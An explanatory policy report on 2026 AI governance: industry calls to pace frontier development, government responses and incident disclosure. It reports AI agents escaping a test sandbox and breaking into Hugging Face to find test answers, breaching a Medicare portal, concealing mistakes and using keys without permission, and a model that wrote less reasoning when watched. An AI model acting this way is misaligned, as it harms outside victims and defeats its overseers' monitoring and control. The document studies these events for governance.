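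CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) describes mixed signals from the American AI industry. OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of GPT-4 in March 2023, but CSET's researchers thought the company's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this message by pushing competitors to hurry. By contrast, Anthropic had held back its model Claude until another company released something comparable, which the researchers treated as a costly signal of restraint. A foreign official studying the industry then could have found evidence of both haste and caution, none of it reflecting a decision by the American government.

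### When a threat needs a reassurance

Some threats work without a new promise. A state warned not to invade its neighbour can comply and be as safe as before, provided it believes the sender will then leave it alone. But a state that stops building powerful AI may become weaker than a rival that continues, so it needs some assurance that the sender will stop too and will not use its advantage to make further demands. Kennedy gave a similar assurance in 1962 when he promised not to invade Cuba, which let Khrushchev withdraw his missiles without leaving the island open to attack.

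Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. If it kept racing, the United States would see the sabotage as an attempt to win and would probably escalate. MIRI likewise suggests that states combine threats with credible assurances and a share of the benefits of AI. Inspections would support both the threats and the assurances, because each state could check whether its rival had exceeded the limits and show that it had not done so itself.

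Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint can undermine each other. Preparations for sabotage make a promise of peaceful intentions harder to believe, and if the state leading the race protects its data centres, it may seem to be preparing to break its promise. A state can reduce this problem by threatening only one of its rival's activities, such as fully automated AI research. The leading state should make its promise early, while other countries can still punish it for breaking its word.

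## Joint warnings by AI developers, their staff and allied governments

Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint between states are still mostly proposals, but AI developers have been issuing warnings since 2023. In the second half of 2026, the heads and senior scientists of competing companies said publicly that AI might soon advance too fast to control. Some of these companies also delayed their own work. Neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to slow down.

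### The statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Elon Musk were among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

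On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. The statement helped bring the subject to the attention of governments, which met at Bletchley that November. It contained no demands on the companies, which continued to race.

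In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that there was little point in a pause in 2023 because the labs would not have known what to do with the time. Their models could not yet deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so he compares studying the safety of those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. On this view, a warning can come too early to be useful. But governments could have used the time to work out how to monitor an agreement, and in 2026 the industry's own staff complained that nobody had done so.

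### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies, employees of about a dozen developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

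According to the statement, the world might one day need to buy time and currently had no way to do it. Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) stresses that the statement contained no call for a pause. The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,293 within about a day. The signatories included Amodei, four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

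OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious. The company said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The signatories agreed on little else in their published comments. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone.

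Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. If Gao is right that they would rather slow down together than race, they are instead in a stag hunt, where public agreement can help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. After 28 July, everyone in the industry knew that senior people at rival companies shared the fear. They still did not know whether any of those companies would slow down, because signing required very little of employees and did not bind their employers.

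The government had a small programme to build on. On 2 June President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would let federal agencies see certain models up to 30 days before release. Early access might help the government judge a finished model, but it would not show how quickly developers were progressing on the next one.

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' answers

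On 12 September Amodei went further and said that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July had shown a collective determination that would be disastrous in a more capable system. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

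He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had. His first step was for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts from organisations such as the testing group METR, with roughly the same access as employees. They would work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do in banks, to report incidents and check whether it followed the practices it advertised. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

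The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Under competition law, rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so the companies would need the government's permission. The third step was to seek an agreement with China.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement in the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT talks, which produced the missile limits of 1972. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

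The heads of three rival companies supported the essay within 48 hours. Altman said that he agreed and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

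Only Altman's answer came with a new commitment. None of the executives said what rate of progress would be too fast, so they could all support pacing while having different speeds in mind.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei took the warning to the United Nations Security Council. They could address American, Chinese and Russian diplomats in the same room, so each government knew what the others had heard. Niels Bohr's warning about the atomic bomb, by contrast, never reached Stalin. Five days later Hinton and Bengio, academics who do not sell frontier models, published a paper with Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Pachocki and Clark hold senior positions at rival companies.

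### Wang's essay and the quarrel over "handover"

The warnings continued into the autumn, but those issuing them began to criticise one another. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory and had earlier helped propose MAIM, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the choices of the next year would have great consequences. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, that an Anthropic mathematician had announced two days earlier after working with the company's model Claude. Wang expected models to automate AI research because he considered it much less demanding than that proof.

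A proof is unusually good evidence for a warning because rivals can check it without trusting the company that produced it. However, it does not show that people would lose control of such a model, which was the claim Wang most wanted readers to accept.

Wang also attacked the belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe, which he called lazy thinking. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and said companies would have to leave their "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path too. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cited Meta's delay of Muse and repeated Zuckerberg's call for all labs to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers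 rather than to AI that improves itself.

Zuckerberg's rule would address the danger that Amodei described. It would also suit Meta, which had billions of users but was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in research. Those two companies therefore had an obvious reason to distrust the rule, although Meta's interest in it does not make it a bad one.

By then, "handover" had become an accusation. Axios reported that executives were criticising a view they attributed to people inside Anthropic, that humanity should eventually give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks this criticism often came from OpenAI, and passes on an observer's remark that Altman's recent interviews contained thinly veiled jabs at Amodei. Amodei rejected the accusation at length. The companies still agreed that self-improving AI was dangerous, but a government that wanted to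 ignore them could now quote one against another.

### What the companies gave up

Several companies backed their warnings with delays or disclosures. The table compares those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Act in 2026 | Cost to the company | What rivals could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Weeks of work on its next models | Little beyond later release dates |
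| Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises and outside hacking tests for several weeks | Some training time | Very little |
| In September OpenAI paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools | Potentially much more, depending on how long it lasted | The release of a newer model by 19 November |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A few weeks of sales, until a successor appeared | That the model was missing, but not why |
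| Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January | At least six weeks | Nothing, unless evaluators report it |
| Both companies admitted embedded evaluators | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Whatever the evaluators may disclose |

OpenAI's pauses were expensive, but they are ambiguous signals. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in internal tests. A company that cared only about its own legal liability and reputation might also have paused to fix these problems. The pauses show that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow down out of concern about the wider race.

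Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, credits OpenAI for the August pause but thinks competition soon took over again. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could recognise it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

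Rodriguez also points to a rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. In a stag hunt, publishing such a rule gives the other companies one more reason to doubt that OpenAI will hold back.

Anthropic's delay is a clearer signal in one respect, because no accident seems to have forced it. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he said a safety incident was not the reason. He said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others.

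The company also planned to test a 14-day wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it to help build the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait was less than a quarter of the minimum he wanted for everyone. The gap shows that even a willing company will do only so much alone, which may be reasonable, since a long wait that its rivals did not share would set it back more and slow the industry less.

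Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Other events may have contributed, and a share price does not measure the customers or researchers a company may lose later. But if investors reward restraint, executives who do not believe in the danger also have a reason to announce delays, which makes this one a weaker signal of real concern.

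By early December OpenAI's August pause was long over, and its September one had probably ended at least in part. Zvi's *AI #195* shows that by 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra with a safety report, which would have been hard to produce without new tests of the kind OpenAI had suspended. The release does not show when the work resumed, or under what new safeguards. Anthropic and Google had also released new models by then, but Anthropic's delay was the only one still running.

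Embedded evaluators could in principle tell rivals whether a pause was real. Anthropic had begun working with them by the time of Dario Amodei's second essay, and OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. But Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that neither company was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised. Companies may restrict access to protect intellectual property, even when they have no misconduct to hide. An evaluator who sees only selected projects can confirm that those projects follow the rules, but cannot rule out a faster project elsewhere in the company.

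OpenAI also proposed a way to measure the speed of progress. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time and suggested using this to help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

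If several companies ran the same test, they could see whose models were improving faster than agreed. However, the score depends on which text they use, and a company could leave out its best model. The score also covers only the first stage of training. Much of a model's skill at hacking or research comes later, when developers train it on tasks, and a company could speed up that stage without changing the score.

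### How governments answered

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

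As in the earlier game between two labs, Bessent's argument is sound if his premise is true and American restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. But by making it in public, he gave Chinese officials more reason to expect the United States to race. His remark and Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" both treat the race as winner-takes-all. The New Indian Express notes that this assumption leaves the least room for agreement in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

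Trump's position had softened somewhat by the end of the month. After meeting Xi Jinping, he agreed to talks on AI, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

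The warnings had therefore moved him from denying the problem to asking companies to police themselves. Amodei welcomed the accord but said that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could put the public in danger. His November essay asked Congress to make five requirements law:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
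- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

Some members of Congress thought this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari had already responded to Wang's essay by asking how many more of the industry's own scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted. The developers' warnings thus gave support to politicians who wanted to go further than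 the developers did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The Chinese Communist Party's *Global Times* said Amodei's plan was an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei asked the United States to slow down while also blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese users' remote access to data centres and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs about chips in his first essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

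A Chinese official reading it would have found a warning about a shared danger inside a plan to keep China behind. In 1967, the American ambassador in Moscow had assured his Soviet counterpart that the United States was not trying to lock in its lead. Amodei could not offer the same assurance, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

### A warning that asked for more speed

In June 2026, a month before "Pacing the Frontier", the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued their own joint warning. The agencies speak for governments, so they were more official than Amodei's supporters, and they were at least as united. But they urged faster adoption of AI for defence.

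This advice was easier for the recipients to accept because following it would not make them fall behind a rival. An organisation that uses AI to find holes in its software before attackers do is safer regardless of what others do. The advice is also compatible with Amodei's, since a country can use today's models more widely while taking longer over the next ones.

The two messages conflict in practice. Faster adoption brings developers more revenue, some of which pays for better models. A rival state also cannot easily tell whether a security agency is buying AI to defend its networks or to attack someone else's. China could read the June statement, issued three months before American executives asked everybody to slow down, as evidence that America's allies intended to speed up.

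### The charge that the warnings serve their senders

A developer that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, ten weeks after Amodei's first essay. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the writing of technology executives, thinks readers should keep the company's position in mind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion.

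Commercial motives cannot explain all of the warnings. Hinton and Bengio had no frontier model to sell. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and later pledged to give away his equity, so he did not stand to profit from a share sale. Altman endorsed an essay by his main competitor that used a failure at OpenAI as its main example. If he had thought the danger imaginary, he would have had good reason to call the essay an attack on his company.

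The motive also matters less when outsiders can check the claim. METR independently investigated the Hugging Face attack, so readers can believe it happened without trusting Amodei. They depend on him more for the forecast that a similar swarm could seize the internet within a year, so it seems reasonable to discount that forecast for self-interest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value because the plan has enough flaws to criticise without questioning his sincerity.

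Karpf's deeper objection is that the industry should not police itself, and he would have the same objection even if every executive were sincere. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. They differ over how much say those companies should have in writing the rules.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His theory fits parts of Amodei's plan. A rich company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a small one, and a leading company loses little if everyone must slow down equally. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, which a company seeking regulation for its own benefit would normally oppose.

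Zvi worries more that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law but treats another as the real one. If a company that cares about safety does this, a less careful one could meet a duty to assess risks by writing a long document without changing its behaviour.

The last charge is that a slowdown helps China. It has some merit, because any time a leader gains by slowing down reduces its lead by the same amount. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, who keep a constant speed. If the Americans work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and all of it after 16 months. In that time they do eight months' worth of development and gain eight months for safety work. A complete stop would use up the lead sooner but gain the same eight months.

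Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Unless the American lead is at least that long, China would have to slow down as well, by choice or because it lacked chips. This is why he combines pacing with export controls. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. If he is right, American companies could slow down for a while without an agreement or the chip controls that led Beijing to dismiss the warning as a trick.

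## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how others were told

Amodei's argument for slowing down drew on past accidents. In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. A developer holds the records of what its agents did, so it may be the only one able to tell the victim. The incidents therefore show how quickly companies pass on bad news about their own products when few rules require them to.

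### Two break-ins

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They were looking for the answers to the test. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

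OpenAI's staff began investigating on 19 July, after a security alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the staff traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents the next day and made this public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

The other break-in had happened a month earlier, unnoticed. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister later released to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,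 at an address for public tip-offs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach two weeks later, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

The table gives Australian dates for Medicare.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies the incident | 20 July, 9 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
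| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July, within about a day | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September, 14 days later |
| Total | 10 days | 97 days |

Tom's Hardware criticised OpenAI for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face, but nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. The Medicare delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI waited at least four weeks after recording the breach. OpenAI may have thought the case was minor because it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Hugging Face had also already disclosed its attack publicly, while Services Australia did not suspect a breach.

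### A warning that stayed inside the company

OpenAI could have prevented the July attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A second alert came on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI opened an investigation into a related security problem. The people leading it did not understand what the first team had seen, so they fixed the immediate faults and let testing resume.

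The May observation was an early warning from people who had no reason to invent it and who worked for the same company as those who could have acted on it. The warning still failed because nobody combined the separate reports. Warning another company or government adds problems of trust and secrecy.

### Reasons to stay quiet

CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew about it but said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it in early September. OpenAI then said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after outsiders reported it. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI was still notifying people in September whom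 its models had affected in less serious ways.

Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Meta made a similar admission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months afterwards.

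A company may decide that it would lose less by hiding an incident than by admitting it. Suppose it would lose 10 units through lawsuits and damaged trust if it admitted the incident, but 40 if outsiders exposed it first. It then expects to lose less by keeping quiet whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in four. A government can change this calculation by punishing concealment more heavily or by protecting companies that report promptly. Punishing every admission may lead companies to report fewer incidents.

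### OpenAI's new timetable

On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six more cases of unexpected behaviour, along with a procedure for disclosing others. In these cases, models concealed mistakes, used a password-like key without permission and put files on the public internet. The public learned of the cases between 38 and 114 days after they were discovered, based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

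Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case for review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. This delay is reasonable because publishing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it may invite other attackers, but these are also the cases in which somebody outside OpenAI most needs to know. The targets apply to public disclosure and do not set a deadline for telling a victim privately.

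The Medicare emails show how the two kinds of notice can conflict. Services Australia did not see OpenAI's message for almost 36 hours, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. It rated the incident "low" in impact. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff read about OpenAI's six-day target and worried that the company might announce the breach first. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, so if OpenAI had published six business days after its email, Albanese would have read about it in the news.

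Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI did take too long, but Albanese's own government also took nine days to pass the message from a public inbox to his office.

### Who has to tell a government

Three sets of rules require developers to report some AI incidents to officials.

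| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |
| European Union code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

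None of these reporting routes reaches the victim. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under the EU code do not go to the public either. If OpenAI had treated the Medicare breach as a serious cybersecurity breach under that code, it would have had to report it to the EU by 17 August, but not to the Australian government.

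Many incidents also fall below the thresholds. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads program files on a statistics server falls far short of that level of harm. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which might include the Hugging Face case. The main European duty applies once a company has put a model on the market, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

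OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with Californian and European law, requires staff to consider after an incident both their legal duties and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". A warning to a foreign victim may therefore depend on the company's judgement. Data-breach laws are of limited help because they usually require the organisation that lost the data to tell its customers, and that organisation may not know about the breach.

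Developers can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member reports that its agents have found a new way out of a test environment, the others can check their own systems. But membership is limited to large developers, so the forum does not directly help health agencies or operators of small websites.

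### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

A 2024 proposal would give developers a way to report danger before it causes any harm. It borrows from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The proposal applies this to dual-use capabilities, abilities of an AI model that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help people defend themselves. It would work roughly as follows:

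1. A developer or an independent researcher discovers that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software.
2. The finder reports this to a coordinator inside the US government. The law would require some reports, and others would be voluntary.
3. The coordinator decides which reports matter and sends them to a group of agencies responsible for that kind of danger, with one agency in the lead.
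4. Those agencies test the claim and prepare defences, often with the developer's help. If the model is good at hacking, for example, they might use it to find and repair weak points in power or water systems.
5. The information becomes public, if at all, only after the defenders have had time to act.

The proposal counts the ability to evade human control as a dual-use capability, so what OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably have qualified. Reporting it then would have warned federal officials about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But someone has to recognise that an event is significant before reporting it, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise the significance of this one.

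Defining a reportable capability is also difficult. If companies are unsure what counts and fear punishment for leaving something out, they may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. If they fear that the legal protections for those who come forward won't cover a report, they may report too little. Many experts interviewed for the proposal thought the existing definitions were too vague.

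The plan is also designed for American agencies. An Australian ministry would hear about a danger only if Washington chose to pass the report on, so the coordinator would need standing agreements with its foreign counterparts. Including a rival government would be even harder, since a description of a new hacking ability might help it develop the same ability.

### When accidents lead to agreements

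OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Many people who expect little from open letters think that a frightening accident could persuade governments to act. A historical review of well-known disasters and scares, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19, found that such events were more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions were already in place. The table applies these conditions to Chernobyl and the AI incidents.

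| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution ready to act | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which both blocs had joined | AI safety institutes, which have no comparable power to convene rivals and draft treaties |
| A clear cause | Radiation from a Soviet reactor | Clear once the developer had checked its records |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Break-ins across borders, but little lasting damage |
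| Political interests that align | Foreign pressure and growing Soviet openness | Australia wanted new rules, but the White House resisted binding ones |
| Solutions ready to use | Technical and legal staff who could draft rules quickly | Reporting laws in a few places |

The Soviet government at first hid the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusual radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. Within five months the International Atomic Energy Agency had produced two treaties, one of which requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The treaties would probably have taken much longer without an existing agency that both blocs trusted.

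Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl whether or not the Soviet Union told the truth. An AI break-in may leave no such evidence for outsiders to detect, and Services Australia did not know about its intruder for 83 days. A treaty modelled on the one adopted after Chernobyl would therefore depend more on honest reporting, or on inspectors with access to developers' records.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no new treaty. Little radiation escaped, and the accident exposed failings that the United States could correct alone. But the American nuclear industry founded an institute that inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators modelled a worldwide association on that institute.

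The ozone case shows that a quick agreement can follow years of preparation. Scientists first proposed in 1974 that industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. When other scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme was already working on the problem and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

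The scale of harm alone does not predict how governments respond. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, and left the dispute over sharing pathogens and vaccines to a later annex. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary action plan. One reason may be that the treaties adopted after Chernobyl had left less to agree on.

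There are too few cases to show which of the five conditions are essential. The review also draws on cases that people often cite in debates about AI, so it may leave out less famous accidents that led to useful agreements. Its evidence that accidents alone are not enough is stronger than its evidence that any particular preparation will work.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's conduct more than the internal alerts had. The company isolated the model responsible and delayed some training. It also says it accepted slower research in return for tighter controls (OpenAI, 2026), and it began publishing incidents before fully fixing their causes. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI did, and Meta followed within weeks, so the first disclosure may have led the others to search their own records or made it easier for them to admit incidents.

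Events so far have been close to Tan's prediction that a warning shot would do little to slow a race, since OpenAI resumed releasing more capable models after its pauses. Tan also thought that distrust of a careless rival might make developers race harder, but there is little sign of this among American developers, perhaps because several of them had found break-ins by their own models.

Governments responded mostly within their own borders. Australia set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its laws and planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not been. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that officials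 thought the company had probably not broken existing Australian law. In the United States, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Delangue wanted the law to make companies publish what their engineers had asked agents to do and what the agents did.

None of this gave a foreign victim a right to a prompt warning, partly because people can interpret the incidents in two ways. Many security experts told reporters that basic precautions could have prevented some of them. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. If the main problem was one company's poor security, the attack resembles Three Mile Island, and better security is a reasonable answer. But if more capable agents will keep getting around better security, other countries have a stake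 in how every developer tests its models. Because the incidents support both interpretations, a government that dislikes regulation can accept that they happened without changing its mind.

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has argued that governments should prepare tools for an AI crisis in advance. The Medicare case suggests some inexpensive ones. A government could give developers a contact who answers at any hour, as the Soviet and American risk centres did. Services Australia had security analysts working around the clock, but OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A government could also decide beforehand which incidents must reach ministers the same day, and agree with developers on who will tell the public and when.

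## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

OpenAI's message about Medicare sat unread in a public inbox because nobody had arranged where to send such a message. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line between their governments for AI incidents. By the end of November they had not said publicly who would answer it or which incidents it would cover.

### From Geneva to Washington

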